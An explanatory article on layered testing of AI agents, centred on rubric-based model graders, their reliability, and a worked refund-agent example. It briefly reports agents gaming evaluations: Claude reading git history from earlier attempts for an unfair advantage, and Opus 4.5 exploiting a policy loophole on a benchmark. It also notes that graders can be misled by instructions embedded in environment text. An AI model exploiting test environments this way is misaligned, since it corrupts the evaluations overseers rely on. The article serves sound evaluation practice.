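# Model-graded behavioural checks in testing pipelines for AI agents

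## What are the layers of an agent's testing pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. It might search a database, read a policy document or issue a payment, then use the result to decide what to do next. Because an agent can take actions, its mistakes can cost money, so teams test agents before release, commonly in three layers. The first layer uses code to check whatever code can check. The second layer consists of model-graded behavioural checks, in which another language model reads the record of short test scenarios and scores the agent's behaviour against written criteria. The third layer is a larger and slower evaluation that puts the agent through many realistic tasks.

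*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines most of the terms that recur throughout the field. A run, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one attempt by an agent at a task. The transcript, also called a trajectory or trace, is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader here is a language model, with its prompt and criteria, that gives a score. Researchers mostly call this an LLM judge, while Anthropic also uses "grader" for scoring by code and by people.

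Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, fetch the refund policy, issue a refund and send a confirmation. The order lists $80 for the kettle and $6 for shipping. The policy allows a refund of the item's price but not the shipping, and gives ten business days for the money to arrive. A good run ends with an $80 refund in the database and a reply that promises the customer exactly that amount.

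### Why one expected answer fails

An ordinary software test gives the program an input and compares the output with a stored answer. The refund agent would fail such a test on most of its good runs, because it might write "I've refunded $80 to your card" one day and "Your $80 is on its way back" the next.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary between runs. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or booking a meeting, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even between runs with identical tool sequences. The tool sequences were much steadier, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. Yagubyan calculated similarity by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer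 sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. The arguments that agents passed to the tools overlapped less, at 0.69.

Those models (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them) are old, and they ran at temperature 1.0, which leaves plenty of randomness in word choice. Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software issues. Half of the runs were at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always pick the same next word, yet one agent's score at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten passes through the benchmark. Floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can change a single word, after which the runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text.

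Exact-match tests would be unreliable even for a perfectly repeatable agent, because many tasks have more than one right answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the scoring code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to this and other faults and a switch to less restrictive agent software. Looser text matching is not a general solution either. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that an invalid response can look just as plausible as a valid one. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* lists exact string matching among the common mistakes in agent testing.

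Yagubyan recommends testing the tool calls and ignoring the text, which works up to a point. Combinations of model and task with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 gave correct results 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. Some of that link is built in, because the measure of correctness counted whether the agent had called the required tools. But Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. In the kettle example, a sensible test should require the identity check to come before the refund but let the agent read the policy before or after it reads the customer's order.

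### Three layers

The layers differ in what they cost, how fast they run, how repeatable they are, and what a team may conclude from a pass.

| | Structural check | Model-graded check | Full behavioural evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One fact in the record or database | One narrow behaviour in a short, defined scenario | Many realistic tasks, with repeated runs |
| Source of the verdict | Code | A grader with written criteria | Code that inspects outcomes, often graders, and human reviewers |
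| Cost | Near zero | An agent run plus one or more grader calls | Hundreds or thousands of runs, plus human time |
| Speed | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Hours, or less with many runs in parallel |
| Repeatability | Same record, same verdict | The verdict can change on the same record | A success rate with a margin of error |
| Refund test | Did the agent refund exactly $80? | Does the reply promise only what the tool results support? | How often do hundreds of simulated customers get the right refund? |

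For the structural check, code compares the amount in the refund call, or in the refunds table, with 80.00. Checks like this are quick enough to run at every code change. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent with 225 checks that never call a language model. They all finish in 2.39 seconds, and a drop in any group of checks blocks the change. Live conversations with the same agent took a median of 73 seconds, and one in twenty took longer than 192 seconds.

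Zhang and colleagues' checks don't involve the model, so they are fully repeatable. A check of the refund amount after a live run gives the same verdict on the same record, but the agent may refund a different amount next time. Zhang and colleagues describe their suite as a detector of drift. A pass means that behaviour still matches the recorded baseline, so any error in the baseline also passes. Their software reports a group with no test cases as "uncovered", where many dashboards would show 100%. Four of their 23 groups were uncovered, including the one for choosing tools.

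Now suppose the agent refunds the correct $80 but falsely tells the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow. The amount check passes. Code would struggle to spot the false promise because the agent can phrase it in endless ways, but a model grader can compare the reply with the policy text that the agent fetched. Anthropic gives a similar sample refund task that combines both kinds of check. One of the grader's criteria is that the response be grounded in the results of the policy lookup. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and did not exceed $100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity. Anthropic advises using code where possible and a model where necessary.

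A pass from the grader is weaker evidence than a pass from code. It shows only that the grader judged the reply to meet this criterion on this run of this scenario, and both the agent and the grader can behave differently on a second run. Badagi and colleagues therefore separate "tests", which give a repeatable pass or fail on a single case, from "evaluations", which give scores over a set of cases and need several runs. In their view, teams that confuse the two either put too much trust in a single pass from a model or waste money on a grader to check something a schema could verify.

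Teams differ in how often they run model-graded checks. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* places them in daily development and in continuous integration, the automatic testing that follows each code change. Zhang and colleagues run their ordering agent live only at night or for a release.

Full behavioural evaluation estimates how often an agent succeeds, such as the percentage of refund requests it handles correctly. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays the customer, the agent works with tools and a database, and code compares the final database with the expected one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used 165 τ-bench tasks from airline and retail support. *τ-Voice* extends the method to spoken conversation with 278 tasks. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) runs 100 simulated callers and gives each its own copy of the software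 and database, so that one call cannot affect another. For the shop, some simulated customers would have broken kettles, some would ask for refunds months too late, and some would demand $500. After each conversation, code would check the refunds table.

Repeating each task matters as much as the number of customers. On Sierra's *τ-Knowledge*, a support benchmark in which agents must find the relevant policy in a knowledge base, the best model in March 2026 passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and only 9.3% on all four of four tries. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, the model would have passed all four tries on about 0.4% of tasks, so it was dependable on a small group of tasks and passed the others only sometimes or never. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that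 always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. They found low consistency across 15 models released up to mid-2026.

The smaller the improvement a team wants to detect, the more runs it needs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 passes through their 500-task benchmark, and a gain of one point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) estimated that telling their agents apart on a single machine-learning task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Testing the shop's agent on 300 simulated customers, with five runs each at 73 seconds a conversation, would take about 30 hours if the conversations ran one after another, and no team does that for every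 edit to a prompt.

The resulting rate also comes from tests with simulated customers, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* finds that they behave differently from human users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank uses simulation to screen changes to its support agent, then evaluates those changes by real business outcomes.

Full evaluations also use model graders. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read complete τ-bench transcripts for violations such as unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks (wrong charges and refunds were the most common), and they list their reliance on this judge as a limitation. Microsoft's STATE-Bench, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes it, compares changed database records by code and uses a model that reads the whole transcript to check requirements that the database does not show. The middle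 layer is therefore defined by its scope as well as its grader. It uses short scenarios fixed in advance, applies narrow criteria and runs frequently. If the shop used a model to check all 300 simulated conversations for unsupported promises, that would be part of a full evaluation, whereas checking five fixed conversations for the same thing after every change to the prompt is a model-graded check.

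### Other ways to draw the layers

The three-layer division is a convention, and authors place the boundaries differently. Most start from the test pyramid of ordinary software engineering, which has many small, fast tests at the bottom and a few slow tests of the whole system at the top.

In January 2026, engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services published a pyramid for structural testing in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026). Their example is an agent that finds events in Munich. Component tests at the bottom confirm that the event-search tool works. Interaction tests in the middle replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns scripted responses, and confirm that the agent calls the tool with the right city and date. Acceptance tests at the top try the full agent from the user's side. Each level runs only if everything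 below it has passed. The interaction tests use no grader. Kohl and colleagues discuss model grading as a method for acceptance tests, but doubt that it is easy to make reliable.

A mock shows whether the software carries out a decision properly, but not whether the real model would make that decision. Kohl and colleagues partly address this by scripting the opening of a conversation and then handing over to the real model. A team could script the kettle customer's conversation up to the point of refund and test only what follows. Kohl and colleagues' evidence for the whole approach is qualitative and comes from case studies, including a driver-assistance agent and an agent that diagnoses cloud failures.

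The AI Assurance Pyramid, which Badagi and colleagues of the consultancy Thoughtworks proposed in May 2026, has five layers:

- Layer 0 covers tools, data formats and prompt templates, without live model calls.
- Layer 1 covers single components, such as one prompt or the retrieval of documents.
- Layer 2 covers one agent's path through a task, including its choice of tools and their arguments.
- Layer 3 covers handoffs and coordination between agents.
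- Layer 4 covers business outcomes: whether users reached their goals and the system kept to the rules.

Tests at higher layers cost more, and their failures are harder to trace to a cause. In the paper's worked example, users' success rate, measured at Layer 4, drops some weeks after a model update. Layer 2 tests show that the agent now passes wrong dates to a tool, and adjusting one prompt at Layer 1 fixes the error.

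These five layers sort tests by the part of the system under test rather than by type of verdict. A check of the refund amount on a live run would belong to Layer 2, although plain code performs it, and graders can be used at any layer from Layer 1 upward. Other schemes divide testing differently. AWS adds a top layer of shadow tests, in which a new version processes a copy of live traffic but its answers never reach users. Chrome for Developers puts model grading beside rule-based checks in everyday testing, whereas Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* puts it at the top.

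## How is a model-graded check written and run?

A model-graded check has five parts: a scenario, written criteria, the evidence the grader sees, a format for its answer, and a rule that turns the answer into a pass or a fail. In the example of the shop's refund agent, code already confirms that the refunds table shows $80, so the grader only has to judge what the agent told the customer.

### Choosing the scenario

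A scenario is useful only if it gives the agent a chance to go wrong. To test for false promises, the team scripts a customer who reports the cracked lid and asks, "How much will I get back, and when?" Without that question, the agent might pass simply because it never mentioned timing. The team puts the order into a fresh test database and sets the policy lookup to return the ten-day rule. Each run needs its own clean copy, because anything left over from earlier runs can help or hinder the agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from previous attempts.

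The scenario also has to be fair. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a run, and that the task should make clear everything the grader will check. The evaluation organisation METR found that several of its own tasks broke the second part of this standard. The stated goal was a certain score, but the grading required a higher one, so models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

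A team can start with a small number of scenarios. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide from OpenAI, recommends 10 to 20 prompts for testing one skill, a set of instructions that a coding agent loads when a task needs them. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small sample to detect.

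Some scenarios should require the agent to hold back. If every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. The shop's tests therefore need a customer who only asks what the policy says and another whose claim comes months too late. For the same reason, Anthropic's tests of web search in its Claude app included questions such as "who founded Apple?", which the model should answer without searching. Kundel and Chua test a skill that sets up new demo apps, and one of their four sample prompts asks for styling on an existing app, for which the agent should not load the skill.

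### Writing the criteria

The criteria together form a rubric. A complete one for the kettle scenario could read:

> **Evidence.** You will see the refund policy, the order, the conversation, and every tool call with its result. Judge only what this record shows, without guessing at the agent's intentions.
>
> **1. Amount.** PASS if the agent tells the customer the refund is $80. FAIL if it gives another amount or no amount. "A full refund" without a figure is a FAIL.
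>
> **2. Timing.** PASS if the agent says the money can take up to ten business days, in any wording ("up to two weeks" is fine). FAIL if it promises the money sooner or gives no time.
>
> **3. Other offers.** PASS if the agent offers nothing besides the refund, or only things the policy allows. FAIL if it promises anything else, such as a voucher or a replacement kettle.
>
> **4. Claimed actions.** PASS if every action the agent says it has completed matches a successful tool call. FAIL if it claims an action that failed or never happened.
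>
> **Answer.** For each criterion, quote the words that decide it, give a one-sentence reason, then answer PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Answer UNKNOWN if the record lacks the evidence you need.

The ban on guessing at intentions comes from the scoring sheet of *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents display in their actions. The separate criteria follow *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that requires rubric items to be clear, atomic (one aspect each), measurable and independent of one another. If the shop replaced all four criteria with "The reply is accurate and helpful", the grader would have no rule for whether a correct amount makes up for a wrong date, and its verdict on the same reply might change from one run to the next.

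The rubric includes borderline cases for a similar reason. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tend to make a grader's scores steadier when the prompt's wording varies. Some behaviours remain hard to define. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared human and model scores on 242 retail and telecom conversations. On the telecom measure of safety around irreversible actions, the human baseline was 0.993, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave about 0.19. Singh and colleagues suspect that the wording on escalation caused the gap, since a grader can credit the agent for handing a risky action to a person or penalise it for not finishing the job. If the shop wants its agent to pass some refunds to staff, the rubric has to specify which ones.

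A team can send the whole rubric to the grader at once or make one call per criterion. Anthropic favours separate calls. The main worry about a single call is the halo effect, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes as a rater's overall impression influencing the ratings on individual criteria. For example, a grader might pass a reply on timing because it is warm and well written, even though its timing is wrong.

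It is less clear whether separate calls make much difference in practice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three fast, cheap language models both ways on 5,003 judgments about essays, chat replies and similar short texts. They compared these graders with "decision models", classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, and reached the same conclusions either way. Price is a weak reason to avoid separate calls on texts like these, because the study's costs work out at roughly 0.04 to 0.4 cents per verdict, though a long agent transcript would cost more.

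Separate calls can also remove useful context. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested graders on answers made to violate certain criteria. In all six settings, the graders identified the violations more accurately when each criterion appeared with its broader heading. A call about criterion 2 should therefore identify the criterion as part of a test of unsupported promises.

### What the grader sees and returns

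A grader given only the agent's final message can check its tone, but not whether "ten business days" is right or whether the refund went through. Applying the rubric above also requires the policy and the tool results. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) similarly gives its graders of customer-service runs the policy and the conversation, including tool calls and results. The team should supply the policy separately, because the transcript won't contain it if the agent didn't look it up.

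Long records are harder to grade. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared graders with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The graders agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment or exhausted its resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result. Short scenarios avoid much of this difficulty.

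The grader's answer needs a format that code can read. Kundel and Chua constrain it with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields that the answer must contain. Each check has an identifier, a true-or-false verdict and a note, and the grader adds an overall verdict and a score from 0 to 100. For the refund check, code should calculate the overall result from the separate verdicts, because the schema lets the grader fail a criterion and still declare an overall pass. The separate verdicts should also allow "Unknown", since a grader limited to true or false has to guess when evidence is missing. Anthropic recommends this option to reduce invented answers.

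The team then has to decide how to treat an unknown verdict. If it counts as a pass, missing logs will make the agent look better. A sensible default is to hold the result and show the run to a person. The team also needs a rule for answers that the software cannot read. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* asks the grader once more and then records a negative verdict, while Rao and Callison-Burch leave unusable verdicts out of their calculations. Leaving them out is risky in a release gate, because one broken grader call could remove the only check on a critical behaviour.

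The kettle scenario could use a strict pass rule. Code first confirms the $80 refund and that the identity check came before it. If either test fails, the run fails and the team saves the cost of the grader. Otherwise the grader runs, and all four criteria must pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states that a rejection by code overrides a grader's approval, and never the reverse. Anthropic describes weighted scoring, in which the combined scores must reach a threshold, and recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Partial credit helps a team see progress during development, but it is a poor way to block false promises, because good marks on other criteria can outweigh the one fault that the check is meant to find.

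Before using the check, the team should test it on replies that they already know should pass or fail. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known good result that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. The team can then copy the good reply and break one criterion at a time, for example by changing $80 to $86 or "ten business days" to "tomorrow". If the grader misses the changed date in such a simple reply, it will probably miss a wrong date in a real run.

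### Scales, comparisons and reference answers

Pass or fail is one of several formats a grader can use. The same refund reply could go to the grader in any of these forms:

| Format | Question for the grader | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no criterion | Did the agent give the correct time for the refund? | Whether the reply meets a fixed requirement |
| Numeric scale | How clearly did the agent explain the refund, from 1 to 5? | Degrees of quality |
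| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two replies explains the refund better? | Which version the grader prefers |
| Reference answer | Does the reply convey the same facts as this model reply? | Whether the reply matches a known good one |

Yes/no criteria suit a gate because they need no cut-off. Model graders also tend to agree with people more when using them. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research agents, moving from three grades to two raised agreement between graders and human annotators by about 20 percentage points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a measure called macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Part of that gain comes from having fewer grades, since a grader choosing at random on evenly distributed labels would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. But the middle grade also causes disagreement. *Agent-ValueBench* had three psychologists and a model score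 100 agent runs from 0 to 2. They agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and in the most common disagreement the model gave full marks (2) to a criterion that a human had judged half met (1).

A scale makes more sense for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), a grader exactly matched the reference label on 87% of yes/no judgments of factual accuracy, but on only 38–58% of judgments on graded scales. It came within one level on 85–93% of the graded judgments, which may be good enough for tracking quality over time. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion in the test, and it may simply have been easier to judge than the others.

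A scale with more points does not necessarily give more information. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of 5 to 10 points and found that three graders agreed most on the 5-point scale, though it used only 30 samples. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found modest gains from using 5 points instead of 3, and no consistent gain from using 7. A score out of 100, like the one in Kundel and Chua's schema, looks more precise than these results justify.

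Averaging scores can also hide a serious failure. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a grader that scores each response from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, and uses code to compare the numbers in the response with the database. If a team averaged six such scores, a reply with five perfect marks and a zero for accuracy would get 4.2 out of 5.

With pairwise comparison, a team doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. Singh and colleagues cite a study of essay marking in which both people and models were more reliable at comparing texts than at scoring them against a fixed standard. But the shop needs to know whether a reply is acceptable, and the better of two replies may still be unacceptable because it promises the money tomorrow. Comparison is more useful when a team is choosing between two versions of a prompt.

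A reference answer gives the grader something concrete to check against, which works well when the facts are fixed. However, the grader may treat the reference answer's wording as the only correct wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* lists this rigidity among the failures for which it found no mechanical remedy, so even careful instructions may not remove it. As a compromise, the refund rubric names the facts that the reply must contain ($80, ten business days) and leaves the wording free.

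### Graders that gather their own evidence

These graders work from the record that the team gives them, but some newer ones can look for more information. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that are themselves agents, which run code, search documents or inspect the environment before deciding.

You et al. write an ordinary grader as ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the material to judge, *C* is the supplied context and ŷ is the verdict. An agentic grader works in a loop. At step *t*, it has notes *s*ₜ, chooses a check *a*ₜ, receives a result *o*ₜ and updates its notes. It bases its verdict on the final notes. The sequence of checks may be fixed in advance or depend on what the grader finds. Several graders voting on the same record are not agentic, since none of them checks anything new.

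Suppose the agent tells the kettle customer that a confirmation email is on its way. A tool-using grader could check the test mailbox, find no email, and fail the claim. A grader with only the transcript might accept the claim because a tool result reported success. Among 34 tool-using graders that You and colleagues categorised by hand, the most common tools were code execution and search. Some graders call a tool according to a fixed rule, others do so only when the evidence seems insufficient, and a few design their own tests.

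Published results are mixed on whether tools make graders more accurate. You et al. compared five agentic graders, which can use tools, with three that reason without them, using benchmarks of paired responses. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, the best agentic grader scored 83.7% and the best grader without tools scored 73.9%. The other four agentic graders scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three graders without tools. On JudgeBench, the best grader without tools scored 67.7% and the best agentic grader 66.7%. Both benchmarks supply finished answers to compare, so they are weak evidence about cases where the deciding information is in a database or a mailbox, where tools ought to help most.

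Tools make a grader more expensive to run and add new ways for it to fail. It may query the wrong record, misread a result, or be misled by instructions in the environment's text. For the shop, read-only access to a snapshot taken at the end of the run would prevent the grader from changing the evidence. If the team already knows that every run must leave an email in the mailbox, a few lines of code can check for it and are cheaper to run than a grader with tools.

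### Repetition and false alarms

Since a grader can give different verdicts on the same record, many teams run it more than once. Block, the payments company, grades each output three times and takes the majority verdict, with a fourth grading if all three differ. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the three gradings always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single grading, at three times the cost.

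Real graders share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared them with the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. By the same formula, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 votes. Independent errors would have given the nine-model panel an accuracy of about 94% on the main dataset. It reached 72.0%, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

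Sentence classification differs from judging an agent's behaviour, but results on tasks closer to agent work are similar. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design software specifications, graded each criterion nine times. A single grading agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average, and the majority of nine on about 91%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when one decision model was confidently wrong, language-model graders repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the graders were independent of it. Repeating a grader call reduces random variation but cannot correct a consistent error, such as misunderstanding the refund policy.

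A majority vote makes sense for combining several grades of one run, but across repeated runs of the agent it can hide the occasional failures that the team wants to find. Suppose the agent makes a false promise in 20% of its runs, and the grader is perfect. If at least three of five runs must pass, the agent passes the check 94% of the time. If all five must pass, it passes 33% of the time. *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends three to five runs per case and looking at the spread of results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 20 runs for safety constraints and rules about the order of actions.

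Strict rules stop more good versions as the suite grows. Suppose the shop has 50 checks and each wrongly flags a good run 2% of the time. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one check flags a faultless build (a new version ready for testing) and stops it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a test that passes 85–95% of the time as acceptably unreliable. That may be tolerable for one test, but 50 independent checks that each pass 95% of the time would all pass on only 8% of builds.

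The shop could take the majority of three gradings, which would cut the share of good builds stopped from 64% to about 6%, but only if the repeated errors were independent, which the evidence above makes doubtful. Blocking a build only when at least three of the 50 checks flag it would lower that share to about 8% with no extra grading, but a false promise flagged by only one check would then get through. It would be better to let a few critical checks block a build on their own, with a person confirming each flag, and use a threshold for the rest. If false alarms cluster because one odd phrase confuses many graders at once, fewer good builds will be stopped than the calculation assuming independence predicts, but those that are stopped will have many flags and look convincingly broken.

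A team can also test the gate with a deliberate fault. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety constraints from the prompts of a system that handles support tickets. The system's policy score fell by 0.97 on one dataset and 0.93 on another, and the gate blocked the change in both cases. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered the policy score on one dataset by only 0.02, or about one ticket in a sample of 60. A gate that blocks a drop this small will probably also block some versions because of noise, so the team should run the unchanged version several times and count how often it fails.

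### When to run the checks

Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations as a first line of defence on each change to the agent and each model upgrade. It separates tests of what an agent might learn to do, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests of what it already does, which should stay close to 100%. Once the refund agent handles the kettle scenario reliably, the scenario becomes a regression test, and a drop in its pass rate is a warning that a change may have broken something.

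Block does not run live models in continuous integration because it finds such tests too expensive, slow and unreliable. Its testing pyramid sorts tests by how much uncertainty a team will tolerate. The bottom level consists of ordinary software tests with a mock in place of the model. The next level replays recorded sessions. Block saves the model's real responses and the tools' outputs once, then feeds them back in later tests and checks that the agent calls the right tools in the right order. The third level consists of repeated benchmarks that measure success rates, which people start when they need them. The top level uses graders with rubrics.

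Like a mock, a recording tests the software around the model, not the model's decisions. If a developer rewrites the code that sends refund requests, replaying the kettle conversation will show whether the new code works. But if the developer adds "reassure the customer that the refund will be quick" to the agent's instructions, only a live run can show whether the agent starts promising that the money will arrive tomorrow.

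The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a team can replay recordings after every code change and run the graded checks only when someone changes the prompt, the tool descriptions or the model. Ten scenarios with three runs each are only 30 conversations, which can run in parallel, so the delay need not be long. Block's point about unreliability is harder to answer, as the 64% figure shows, but it is mainly an argument against letting every flag stop a release. The shop could run its checks on each prompt change and send the flags to a developer, letting only the few checks that have proved dependable stop a release automatically.

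### What teams do in practice

The best available figures on actual use come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey included 86 systems in production or pilot use, but only 31 respondents in that group answered the question about evaluation methods. Human evaluation was the most common method (74%), followed by model graders (52%) and rule-based checks (42%). Among these respondents, 39% combined a model grader with human checking.

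Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as relying primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, so the figure includes everyone who used human evaluation, whether or not it was their main method. With 31 answers, the 52% for graders has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The survey also covered evaluation in general, including checks after release, so it doesn't measure how many teams use graders to decide whether to release an agent.

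Every interviewed team that used a model grader paired it with human review. Typically the grader gave a confidence score for each response, and the team sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Anthropic describes a similar pattern at the video-editing company Descript, which moved from manual grading to model graders. Its product team sets the criteria, and the company periodically compares the graders' results with human judgment. Keeping up human review takes a lot of time. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed roughly 24 to 36 minutes for each voice conversation.

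Many teams work less formally. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 and found practices ranging from "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression, to organised evaluation programmes. Some teams collected plenty of results but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model, so they did not know what to fix. A rubric that has separate criteria and requires the grader to quote evidence makes that diagnosis easier. If the kettle run fails only on timing, and the grader quotes both the promise of "tomorrow" and the policy's ten business days, the developer knows that the lookup worked and the agent misused the result.

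## What does a model-graded check add to the other layers?

A team needs a model-graded check only where it catches faults that code misses, or catches them earlier than a full evaluation would. Code is better for anything a rule can express, partly because it shows the developer exactly which condition failed. But a rule works poorly when it has to cover every acceptable way of doing a task.

### Where code rejects good work

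CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% came from a change of agent software rather than from fixing the rigid grading that rejected "96.12". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that the score went from 42% to 78%, with the grading unchanged, when the benchmark's developers replaced their standard agent software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Correcting faults in the grading and the tasks added the other 17 points. The developers read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks and marked them all correct, and they removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset from a dead web address. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both results: 77.78% when graded by code alone and 95.5% after manual checking.

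The developers had tried to make the grading tolerant by running each task by hand three times and accepting any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further result should fall. With three runs, the standard formula puts the limits about five standard deviations either side of the mean. But when all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so the range shrank to a single point and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were loosely worded, and the code rejected answers based on valid readings of them.

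Weak agents had rarely exposed these faults. The best score was around 20% when the developers built the benchmark, whereas Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by a correct method that they had not expected. The same thing could happen to the shop's tests. If a team writes its structural checks around the habits of today's agent, a better model may fail them, and the drop will look like a regression. Anthropic describes a similar case on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. (An airline might prefer the agent that fails to find it.)

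Rigid code can also pass bad work. The CORE-Bench developers mention that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

None of this proves that a model grader would have done better, because people corrected the CORE-Bench scores by hand. A slightly wider tolerance would have accepted "96.12" without a model. The case for a grader is stronger when an agent uses a valid method that nobody expected, because a developer can't write a tolerance for it in advance.

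### Gaps in the code layer

Many teams could still get more from code-based tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten large open-source agent systems, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw, and traced which lines of each program depend on the model's output. In the refund agent, these would include the lines that read the amount from the model's tool call, check it and pass it to the payment service. These lines made up 22% of the code on average. The projects' own tests ran only 44% of them, with a range from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

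A test can run a line without checking what it does, so Xiong and colleagues also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of the planted faults. Coverage was worst where an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened in the run. In a sample of 700 decision points, tests exercised every possible result for 38% of those that handle tool calls, but only 18% of those that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work.

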